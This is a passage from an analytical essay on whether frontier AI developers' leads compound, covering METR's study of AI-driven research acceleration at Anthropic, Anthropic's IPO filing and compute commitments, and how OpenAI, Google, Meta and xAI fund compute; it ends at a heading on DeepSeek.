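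Epoch's table also leaves out cost. Many of its results come from models running at their most expensive settings, and a record that costs twenty times as much per task is of limited use to a customer. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.5 percentage points higher than Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. The comparison is OpenAI's own and not quite like for like, since Fable's score covers only 113 of the 122 tasks. Still, a cost difference anywhere near that size could affect revenue more than a few points of capability.

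The index also doesn't measure how many people or businesses use each model, although their payments drive the reinvestment loop. The developer in first place may well not have the largest market share. Google held the record for about three weeks on each occasion, which is little time for a large company to test a new model, rewrite the software it has built around the old one and sign a contract. A business can also use more than one supplier. PYMNTS notes that Meta released a very cheap model in November for routine work, with a larger model doing the planning. A customer that works this way can pay two developers for the same job, and a developer can keep much of its income without having the best model.

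### AI that does AI research

Past leads might be a poor guide to future ones if AI systems are now doing much of the research. A developer with the best model could use it to build the next one, while its rivals would have to use weaker models. Most of the runaway leads in Sytsma's simulations arose this way.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much of AI development is automated. It divided the making of its models into 378 kinds of task and rated each one monthly on a scale from 0, for no AI, to 5, for full automation. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level request and a person approves the result. According to Globaia, Claude led 1% of the work in March 2026, 3% in April, 12% in May, 14% in June, 22% in July and 26% in August, and no task was fully automated.

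Claude also produced the ratings, which is an obvious weakness. Anthropic compared them with ratings by its staff, and the two matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two employees rating the same task matched exactly only 35% of the time, so the disagreement comes largely from the scale itself. A bigger problem is that the share of tasks Claude leads doesn't measure how fast research moves. Epoch's map of research work puts choosing what to study and dividing up compute near the bottom of the scale. If those decisions limit the pace of research, Claude could lead many tasks without bringing the next model much closer.

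Anthropic's published estimates of how much AI progress has sped up rose during the autumn but stayed below a doubling. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate was at least 1.5x in the document that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7x in the one for Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cunningham and colleagues were similarly cautious in their September calculation, which found the research loop still too weak to sustain itself.

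METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then spent 11 weeks inside the company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first outside study of the question with access to a developer's internal data on this scale. METR fitted a trend to the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, on the company's own version of the capabilities index. Scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that training compute didn't simply start growing faster, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

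The evidence is weaker than those figures suggest. The estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyses the benchmarks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and most of the tests have clear right answers, unlike much real work. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how the researchers arrived at 80%.

The estimate drops to 1.4x when the trend includes other developers' models, which is the most relevant result for the question of leads. METR suggests that earlier models from other companies may have been more closely tuned to these benchmarks, in which case 1.4x is too low, or that Anthropic was behind in 2025 and has been catching up, in which case 1.4x is more accurate. Epoch's table supports the second explanation, at least in part. In October 2025 Anthropic's best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was 3.6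 points below GPT-5 Pro, or about three months behind at the frontier's usual pace. By June 2026 the difference was 0.3 points. Some of Anthropic's extra speed was therefore catching up, which is easier than pulling ahead because a follower can see what has already worked.

### One jump or a compounding loop

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks the effect is recent, large and likely to grow. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be multiplying researchers' labour if overall progress has doubled in speed. Capability grows through more training compute and better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total, and she uses a range of 2x to 3x. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments.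 If the two matter equally and only labour increases, it must increase by the square of the speedup in discovery, which gives 4x to 9x. Because the easiest discoveries are made first, she raises her estimate for today to about 10x.

Staff at Anthropic gave a similar answer. In informal polls and interviews, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. This is weak support. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it criticised the company's reliance on a staff survey, partly because METR's earlier research had shown that such answers tend to be badly calibrated. The step from 2x to 10x also depends on labour and experiments mattering equally. If labour matters more, a smaller boost to researchers would be enough.

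Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration at the time.

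The acceleration in METR's data could be a single step up to a faster pace or a loop in which each gain speeds up the next, and the data fit both about equally well. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose results Globaia reproduces, calculates that 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the old rate if the current pace holds, and four or five if the gains compound. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the study.

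Compounding progress lengthens a developer's lead only if its rivals don't speed up too. If two developers started level and one advanced 29 points a year while the other advanced 14, then after a year the slower one would need about 13 months to reach the faster one's score, several times the usual delay since 2024. No comparable study exists for OpenAI or Google, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's internal pace is exceptional. The best public score rose from 161 in April 2026 to 174 in November, a pace of over 20 points a year if the two editions of the index are comparable. But several companies shared the record during that time, so the rise doesn't look like one developer breaking away.

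If all AI developers speed up together, rivals could stay three months behind the leader while the gap in capability doubles from 3.5 points to about 7. A rival's customers would then spend the same three months using a noticeably worse product.

How long any such advantage lasts depends on how easily others can learn what produced it. KSL quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defending the redactions by saying that describing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". If a few pages of explanation would help competitors that much, part of Anthropic's advantage is knowledge that any departing researcher could take with them.

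## How far Anthropic's revenue pays for its compute

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed the prospectus (Form S-1) for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The prospectus gave outsiders their first full set of accounts from a company whose main business is frontier models. In November, Anthropic added its third-quarter results and the total it has committed to spend, nearly all of it on compute.

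### Revenue against compute costs

Anthropic's booked revenue (not its run rate) was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express. In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33.24 billion, 13 times as much as in the same months of 2025.

Compute costs rose much more slowly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* puts compute and infrastructure at $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025, twice revenue, and at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55% of revenue. Two more figures help to fill in the other periods. Compute cost $7.3 billion in the whole of 2025, according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that the nine-month cost rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, between 2025 and 2026. Subtraction gives most of the remaining numbers:

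| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16bn | $2.33bn | $2.00 | −$2.1bn |
| Second half of 2025 | $3.43bn | $5.0bn | $1.45 | −$6.0bn |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73bn | $3.4bn | $0.72 | −$1.7bn |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56bn | $5.6bn | $0.48 | +$0.97bn |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96bn | $9.8bn | $0.58 | −$0.57bn |

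Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. The profit came from timing as well as efficiency. Anthropic had ordered most of its capacity well in advance, so its costs for the quarter were largely fixed when demand surged, and it met the extra demand with chips it was already paying for.

By the third quarter, Anthropic didn't have enough of those chips. It bought $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Compute spending rose about 75% from the previous quarter while revenue rose 47%.

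Under the simplest version of the earlier growth equation, a lead widens by itself only if 1% more compute brings in more than 1% more revenue. For each 1% rise in compute spending, revenue rose about 1.8% between the first and second quarters and about 0.7% between the second and third. Neither number isolates the effect of compute, because some of the third-quarter increase in spending reflected higher prices rather than more chips, and research compute raises revenue only later. Still, the 1.8% came from an unusually good quarter and would be a poor basis for predicting how the loop between revenue and compute will behave.

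Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from about 2.4x to about 1.5x. thezvi attributes this partly to a run of Claude models that users disliked while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Understanding AI suggests that demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and its other products may be approaching saturation. A chip shortage may also have limited growth. The expensive short-term contracts support this explanation, since Anthropic had little reason to pay extra for capacity it couldn't fill. More compute would bring in more revenue if chips were the limit, but if customers were moving to OpenAI, it would help only once it had produced a better model.

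Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, the same margin as in the second quarter. However, Anthropic's own adjusted margin fell from about 19% to about 15%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*.

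### What each dollar of revenue buys

Anthropic runs all its work on one shared pool of chips and doesn't publish an exact split between research and customers. Tom's Hardware estimated one from the cost categories in the filing. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers and at most $0.64 billion to serve free users. At least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and Anthropic's internal use of Claude. Serving customers took at most 27% of compute, compared with up to 44% a year earlier.

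On these estimates, each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 went roughly as follows:

| Use | Cents per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|
| Compute for paying customers | 15 |
| Partner fees, marketing and free users | 20 |
| Compute for training, research and internal use | 36 |
| Staff and everything else | 33 |
| Total | 104 |

Selling access to Claude is very profitable by itself. Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. It still made an operating loss because it used more than twice as much compute for research and internal work as for serving customers.

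If Anthropic cut research, it could report a large profit, but that profit might not last because customers would soon be comparing its ageing model with newer ones from other companies. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI take over the research on its own successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. For a developer that wants to stay at the frontier, research compute is therefore closer to a running cost than to an optional investment.

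The 85-cent figure may also make the business look stronger than it is. Anthropic didn't have enough chips to meet demand, so it spent less on serving customers than it otherwise would have. Its revenue also includes some of the fees kept by cloud companies, because Anthropic records the full price of certain cloud marketplace sales as revenue and the cloud company's fee as an expense. About 48% of first-half revenue came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Partner fees rose by $2.7 billion from the first half of 2025, and subtracting that increase from revenue raises compute's share of revenue from 55% to about 66%.

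### Why most of the $80.7 billion loss is an accounting charge

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, five times its revenue. Most of the loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. If an investor lends $1 billion and the shares the note converts into later become worth $3 billion, the company records a $3 billion liability and a $2 billion loss, even though it has paid out nothing.

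Anthropic's valuation rose so quickly that these notes and similar instruments produced a charge of $72.4 billion. Revaluing agreements to issue more notes added another $8.8 billion, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Adding the operating loss of $0.7 billion and subtracting the more than $1 billion in interest that Anthropic earned on its cash gives almost exactly the reported total. These charges don't reduce the money Anthropic can spend on chips, but existing shareholders will own a smaller part of the company once the notes convert.

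Cash flow is a better guide to whether the loop can pay for itself. Parekh reports that Anthropic's operations generated a net $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, after using a net $1.5 billion in the first half of 2025.

Nearly all of Anthropic's cash nevertheless came from investors. It had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion, so it had used only about $9.4 billion of outside money since its founding. thezvi quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis as calling this probably the most efficient scaling of a business in the history of capitalism. Anthropic still has no retained earnings. Its losses to date, excluding the revaluations, totaled about $20 billion.

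In November 2025, when its revenue run rate was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* traces nearly $50 billion of debt connected with that plan, much of it arranged in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue surged. Lenders were relying on growth that Anthropic hadn't yet achieved, and on the chip designer Broadcom, which partly guaranteed the debt.

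### How much compute Anthropic has ordered

Reports of Anthropic's commitments range from $518 billion to more than $900 billion because they count different contracts. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* gives the lowest total, which comes from a confidential draft of the prospectus. That total covers six partners: $161.2 billion in equipment leases through Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, up to $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and about $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD.

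Several of these deals had grown by the time Anthropic published its filing in October. The xAI contract, now with SpaceX's AI business, had reached $120.5 billion, and Anthropic had disclosed deals with two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* adds up seven named contracts, leaving out AMD, and gets roughly $637 billion. Tom's Hardware adds AMD and a further $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to spend on Google-designed chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031. The total is then $782 billion to $807 billion, which explains the common figure of about $800 billion. This total mixes minimum payments, maximum payments and estimates.

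UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* gives another total, $542 billion to $567 billion. This is the sum of $417 billion of recent agreements and the same planned purchases of Google-designed chips.

On 2 November, Anthropic published its own total of $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, and an update eight days later raised the figure to $900.9 billion. This is the most complete total, but it leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may pay under agreements without fixed amounts. Including those payments, the company expects to spend more than a trillion dollars by 2045.

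About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the 12 months to September 2027, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. That would have covered almost two years of payments at the first year's level, but less than a third of the amount due by the end of 2030.

### What happens if growth slows

Many of the contracts require Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less with Google than it promised, for instance, it must pay Google the difference. Commitments like these made up about 80% of the $518 billion in the September draft. They make compute a fixed cost, so Anthropic owes the same amount even if its sales fall.

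Revenue is much less certain. Customers who pay by usage provided 79% of it in the first nine months of 2026, and five customers accounted for about a quarter. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many customers have no long-term contract and can reduce their spending at any time.

The $70.7 billion due over the next year can be set against different rates of revenue growth:

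| Revenue growth per quarter | Revenue, October 2026 to September 2027 | Committed spending per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 47%, as in the third quarter | $194bn | $0.36 |
| 25% | $122bn | $0.58 |
| 10% | $87bn | $0.82 |
| None | $68bn | $1.04 |

Anthropic's revenue needs to grow about 25% a quarter to keep compute at its third-quarter share of revenue. That is roughly half its latest growth rate, but it would still multiply quarterly revenue by 2.4 in a year. The 47% row may be unrealistic unless Anthropic buys more compute, because it implies about $2.74 of revenue per dollar of compute, well above the $2.08 in its best quarter.

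Anthropic's compute commitments average about $117 billion a year from the end of September 2027 to the end of 2030. If compute spending stayed at the same share of revenue as in the third quarter, Anthropic would need revenue of about $200 billion a year to support these commitments, three times its current pace.

Anthropic could cut its compute costs by up to $37 billion a year by canceling its SpaceX contract. It can do so on 90 days' notice once the contract's initial periods end in January and March 2027. SpaceX can cancel too, and might do so when chips are scarce and Anthropic most needs them.

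Slower growth could also make borrowing more expensive. Anthropic can pay some of its Broadcom leases by issuing up to $42 billion in convertible notes at 9% interest. If it misses the revenue targets in that agreement, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 15% below the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Under a separate guarantee, Broadcom might have to cover up to about $43 billion if Anthropic stopped paying for leased equipment.

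Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said early in 2026 that misjudging growth by one year could bankrupt the company. He said this before most of the year's fundraising, and a large cash reserve makes such a mistake easier to survive.

### The share sale and what it pays for

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. As of 10 November, it planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, and another $26 billion of shares directly to chosen investors in a private placement. It expected to raise $84.6 billion in total after costs, which would cover about 2.2 years of compute at the third-quarter rate of spending, or 1.2 years of the payments coming due.

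Demand was strong enough for a larger sale. Anthropic and its founders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion goes to the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The private placement brings that to about $105 billion, enough for 1.5 years of the payments coming due. The banks that handled the sale could buy up to another $12.2 billion of shares.

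The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) puts Anthropic's cash after the sale at about $230 billion, which would probably last several years even if revenue stopped growing. If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, other costs stayed at their third-quarter level and Anthropic paid every commitment on schedule, it would lose about $26 billion in the first year and $72 billion in each year after that. The cash would then run out around the middle of 2030. Cancelling the SpaceX contract or borrowing more would make it last longer, while higher interest payments would make it run out sooner.

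Anthropic's revenue now comes close to paying for the compute it already uses, including compute for research, but doesn't yet pay for the much larger amount on order. The listing and private placement raised about 27 times the cash that Anthropic's operations generated in the first half of the year, so outside capital still funds most of the preparation for expansion. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic will probably not sell more equity for the foreseeable future, which would leave customers and lenders to provide whatever its reserves can't cover.

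Investors' support for Anthropic also complicates the argument that the highest earner should keep pulling ahead. Anthropic had revenue of only $386 million in 2024, when OpenAI's run rate was already $6 billion. It later caught up, partly because investors paid for compute that its revenue could not cover.

Whether Anthropic now has a growing lead also depends on what other developers earn and spend. OpenAI hasn't published comparable accounts, and it records only its own share of certain partner sales, so its revenue looks smaller next to Anthropic's than it would under Anthropic's method. Anthropic's compute costs also can't be converted directly into computing power, because the company doesn't disclose how many gigawatts it uses or how its spending divides among its four types of chip, and in the third quarter it paid more for some of the same kind of capacity. A rival with cheaper chips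 could match its compute while spending considerably less.

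## How Anthropic's rivals pay for compute

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against about $17 billion at Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But a developer can make up for lower AI earnings by buying chips with money from investors, lenders or an older business.

If a leader and a follower spend equal amounts of outside money on compute, the ratio between their totals narrows. Suppose the leader has 2 units of compute and the follower has 1. If each buys 1 more with investors' money, the ratio falls from 2:1 to 3:2, and if each buys 8 more, it falls to 10:9. The ratio stays at 2:1 only if the leader gets twice as much new money as the follower. To narrow it, the follower needs a larger share of the new money than its share of the existing compute, which is a third in this example.

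### When a company's own cash matters

In the simplest theory of finance, a company doesn't need its own cash to fund a good project. *The Cost of Capital, Corporation Finance and the Theory of Investment* (Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller, 1958) analyses a market with no taxes or bankruptcy costs, in which everyone has the same information. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and will return $12 billion in a year, and investors want 10% for that kind of risk. The return is worth $10.9 billion today, so a company with no cash can cover the cost by selling claims on it. A rich company gains nothing by using its own money, because it could earn the same 10% elsewhere. In such a market, a follower with equally good projects can always raise the money to keep up.

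Investors often can't tell how good a project is, or make sure that managers spend the money well. They then charge more for funding or refuse it, which gives an advantage to companies with their own cash. Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen (1988), in *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment*, looked for this effect in more than 400 American manufacturers between 1970 and 1984. They assumed that companies paying very low dividends were short of cash. At those companies, an extra dollar of cash flow went with about 46 cents of extra investment, compared with 23 cents at companies paying high dividends.

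Kaplan and Zingales (1997) re-examined the low-dividend companies and found that the link between cash flow and investment was strongest at those with the easiest access to funds. Cash flow may partly reflect rising demand, which gives any company a reason to invest.

A richer rival can also exploit a company's dependence on investors. In *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, Bolton and Scharfstein (1990) model investors who can't verify a company's profits. The company could claim poor results and keep the money, so investors threaten to stop funding it if it reports poor results. That threat gives a rich competitor a reason to make the company's results worse, for instance by cutting prices. The price cut is profitable if it costs the competitor less than the added chance that investors withdraw, multiplied by the extra profit from having one fewer competitor.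 Investors can discourage this by committing money in advance, but that gives them less control over the company's managers.

OpenAI, which had lower revenue than Anthropic, cut prices aggressively in 2026. It could afford to because investors had already supplied the cash. At the end of September it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before its share sale, so the two companies had similar reserves despite the difference in revenue.

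### OpenAI: investors and years of planned losses

OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. A year later it secured commitments of $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, from investors including Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank and Microsoft. Its plans assume that it will need much more. The Financial Times saw a company presentation from July 2026 with forecasts to the end of the decade, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* gives the main totals:

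| OpenAI's forecast for 2026 to 2030 | Total |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $840bn |
| Compute and infrastructure | −$856bn |
| Other spending | −$262bn |
| Free cash flow | −$278bn |

OpenAI therefore expected to spend slightly more on compute over five years than it would earn, and to cover about a quarter of all its spending with cash reserves and new capital. The presentation showed the money from March running out by 2028, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026).

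OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Its third-quarter operating loss was about $13.5 billion, or $1.35 for every dollar of revenue, compared with about 3 cents for Anthropic. But OpenAI's losses are growing more slowly than its sales. Interfax's *CNBC сообщил об инвестраунде OpenAI на $15 млрд* reports that the loss before stock-based pay rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion between the second and third quarters, while revenue rose by about half.

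Estimates of OpenAI's annualized revenue conflicted in the autumn. On 29 September, Axios cited unnamed sources who said it was nearing $70 billion (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). Nine days later, Mills put it at $50 billion (2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). A source also told Reuters that OpenAI had given investors a September figure of almost $50 billion (KSL, *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*). Dina traces the discrepancy to OpenAI's investors (2026, *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*). The $70 billion figure was what OpenAI expected for the end of the year.

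The lower figure fits the booked revenue better. Revenue of $10 billion in a quarter is $40 billion a year, and a company growing by nearly half each quarter would end the quarter with a run rate well above that. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, also confirmed in November that the run rate had been close to $50 billion.

OpenAI's figure was still $50 billion at the end of November. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times attributes the stall largely to a lacklustre response to GPT-6.2 and says the figure was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook for the quarter. That implies an outlook of about $62 billion, below the $70 billion investors had heard in October.

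OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027. Starting from a $50 billion run rate, revenue would have to grow by about 32% every quarter that year. If revenue stayed flat and OpenAI spent what the forecast implies, it would burn about $95 billion instead of $40 billion. Serving fewer customers would save some money, but much of the spending is hard to cut. OpenAI has signed about $750 billion of compute commitments to the end of the decade, compared with about $452 billion at Anthropic through 2030. If both companies receive and pay for what they have ordered, OpenAI will have bought more compute than Anthropic, even though it now earns less.

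### Google and Meta: profits from older businesses

Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, pay for AI mainly with profits from advertising and, in Alphabet's case, also from cloud services. According to their annual results, Alphabet's operations produced about $165 billion of cash in 2025, and it spent $91 billion on data centres and other capital projects. Meta's operations produced about $116 billion, and it spent $72 billion. That left the two companies with about $117 billion combined, close to what OpenAI raised in its record round.

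Only part of this capital spending goes to frontier models. Google's data centres also run its search engine and serve cloud customers, including Anthropic, and Meta uses AI chips to select posts and advertisements. Still, before training a particular model, neither company has to persuade outsiders that the model will earn back its cost.

Even these profits may not cover the companies' planned spending. In February 2026, Alphabet announced plans to roughly double its capital spending, to more than its operating cash flow from the year before. Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, according to the newsletter AI Central (2026). Its operating cash flow would have to grow by 17% to 25% to cover that, before paying any dividends.

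Meta has already turned to lenders, selling $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 at interest rates between about 4% and 6%. That month it also agreed to a $27 billion deal for its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the site, and Meta rents it. Meta can end the lease after a few years but has promised the owners some compensation if the site loses too much value.

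Lenders can count on Meta's advertising business to repay them, so these low interest rates don't prove that its AI projects are safer than anyone else's. Meta's shareholders bear most of the risk. In Modigliani and Miller's market, the cheap debt would give Meta no advantage, because shareholders would demand a higher return for bearing that risk. In practice, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so other shareholders have little power to demand anything of Meta.

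Freedom from outside scrutiny doesn't guarantee good models. Between March 2023 and June 2026, Google and Meta had far more cash from their own operations than OpenAI or Anthropic, yet Google held the record on the Epoch index for only about six weeks and Meta never held it. A large advertising business can keep a developer competing for years, but so far it hasn't led to a long lead.

### xAI: shares in SpaceX and borrowed money

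Elon Musk's xAI started without large AI revenue or an older business to fund it. In July 2025 it borrowed $5 billion, most of it at 12.5% interest. At that rate, interest on $5 billion is $625 million a year, more than twice what Meta would pay. xAI also raised about $5 billion from investors that month, and another $20 billion by selling shares in January 2026. A month later SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI, paying in SpaceX shares.

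The merger gave xAI access to SpaceX's revenue and, from June, to the stock market. SpaceX listed at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, according to AI Central. Shareholders who wanted to invest in rockets now also finance AI models, and they can't easily stop funding either business without selling their stake in both.

SpaceX also receives money from Anthropic, whose contract to use its compute is worth up to $37 billion a year, more than the $35 billion that OpenAI expects to earn from all its customers in 2026. In the short run, this probably increases Anthropic's lead over xAI, because SpaceX can't use the chips for its own models while Anthropic is renting them. Later, SpaceX can spend the rent on chips for its own use, so Anthropic's earnings could help xAI catch up.

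### What happened when capital tightened in October 2026

Technology shares fell in October 2026 as investors questioned whether spending on data centres would pay off. The Nasdaq 100 index lost 6.65%, its worst month since March 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI IPO Valuation Target Reportedly Trimmed By $150B*. More than half of that loss came on the last trading day, 30 October, which was also OpenAI's deadline for investors to commit to its new funding round.

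OpenAI had begun raising money in September, when enthusiasm was high. Rai (2026), in *Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn*, reports the first cut, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Funding Target Cut By $10 Billion As AI Slumps* the second, both based on the Financial Times:

| Date in 2026 | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| March | $122bn committed | $852bn |
| September | $30bn sought | $1.4tn |
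| By 23 October | $30bn sought | $1.25tn |
| 31 October | $20bn sought | $1.25tn |
| Early November | About $11bn raised | $1.25tn |
| Early December | Still about $11bn, with the deadline extended | $1.25tn |

*OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that CNBC separately confirmed the cut to $20 billion. CNBC also reported in November that OpenAI had raised $15 billion, but in December the Financial Times still put the figure at $11 billion. In *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, Faisal (2026) relays an adviser's account that not one wealthy client was interested and that existing investors needed "lots of arm twisting".

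Investors from the United Arab Emirates, including the state-backed fund MGX, were expected to be the largest participants. Their terms included an option for OpenAI to lease new computing capacity in the region.

During the same weeks, Meta's shares fell 7% in a single day, yet the company raised the lower end of its spending range for the year. The company that depended on investors had to reduce its plans, while Meta, which had its own profits, did not, roughly as Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen would predict. The comparison is imperfect because Meta had already spent most of its 2026 budget by late October, and several other large technology companies announced capital spending below analysts' estimates.

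OpenAI's difficulty, too, had causes besides a shortage of capital. The market fell soon after reporters corrected the $70 billion revenue figure. Anthropic published its accounts four days before OpenAI's deadline, which let investors compare the two companies in detail for the first time. Some had also planned to wait to see the price of Anthropic's shares before putting more money into OpenAI.

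The share price also matters. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion including the new money, $20 billion buys only 1.6% of OpenAI, whereas the $122 billion in March bought about 14%. OpenAI could have offered cheaper shares, and even at March's valuation it would have given up only 3.5% of the company for the original $30 billion. The weak response therefore shows that investors disliked the price, but not how much they would have provided at a lower one. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that they "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another".

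Borrowing is a poor substitute for now, because OpenAI has no rating from the major credit agencies and lenders would charge it a high rate. Trouble at one developer can also raise costs for the others. In December, news of OpenAI's stalled revenue contributed to a wider sell-off in which South Korea's main share index fell 5.2% in a day, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*. A developer funded by advertising could keep building through a slump like this, while Anthropic and OpenAI would both pay more for new funding.

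### Do investors back several developers or the leader?

Investors might keep several developers in the race, either to spread their bets or because they think the leader's shares cost too much. Alternatively, they might put most of their money behind whoever is ahead, which would make the reinvestment loop stronger than the leader's own earnings could. The record for 2026 gives some support to both:

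| Period in 2026 | Raised by Anthropic | Raised by OpenAI | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to mid-October | About $100bn | $122bn | 55% |
| Late October to early December | About $105bn | About $11bn | 9% |
| Total | About $205bn | About $133bn | 39% |

OpenAI's 39% share of the new money was nearly proportional to its revenue, which was 37% of the two companies' combined total in the third quarter. Over the whole year, outside capital barely changed the ratio between them. The companies count revenue differently, so the two-point difference means little.

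The change during the year is much larger. At the time of its March round, OpenAI was still earning more than Anthropic. It was taking in $2 billion a month, or about $6 billion a quarter, while Anthropic took in $4.7 billion in the first quarter. By autumn Anthropic was well ahead and received most of the money. Investors may have backed the company they saw as the leader both times. In that case, capital would strengthen a lead while it lasted but move quickly to a rival that overtook the leader.

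Investors put roughly $40 billion into Anthropic before 2026, while it was still a distant second to OpenAI. Many of them also back OpenAI. Nvidia and Microsoft took part in OpenAI's March round and in the private placement that accompanied Anthropic's listing. As suppliers, they have their own reasons to want more than one large customer.

The autumn figures probably exaggerate investors' shift towards Anthropic, because they compare Anthropic's stock market listing with a stopgap private round at OpenAI. OpenAI has postponed its listing to the first half of 2027, which will allow a fairer comparison. It has raised about $11 billion so far, and would need about $62 billion from the current round and the listing together to receive 37% of the money the two companies raise from this autumn onwards. This assumes Anthropic sells no more shares before OpenAI lists.

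OpenAI's valuation and the identity of its investors will matter as much as the amount it raises. If it raises $50 billion or more from new investors at a much lower valuation, they will have kept a weaker competitor in the race. If it can't raise that much even at a steep discount, or gets it mainly from existing backers and suppliers protecting what they already have at stake, the case that capital goes to the leader will be much stronger. A cut in OpenAI's $750 billion of compute orders would be stronger evidence still, since falling behind in funding would then have left it behind in compute.

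## DeepSeek and the copying of leading models

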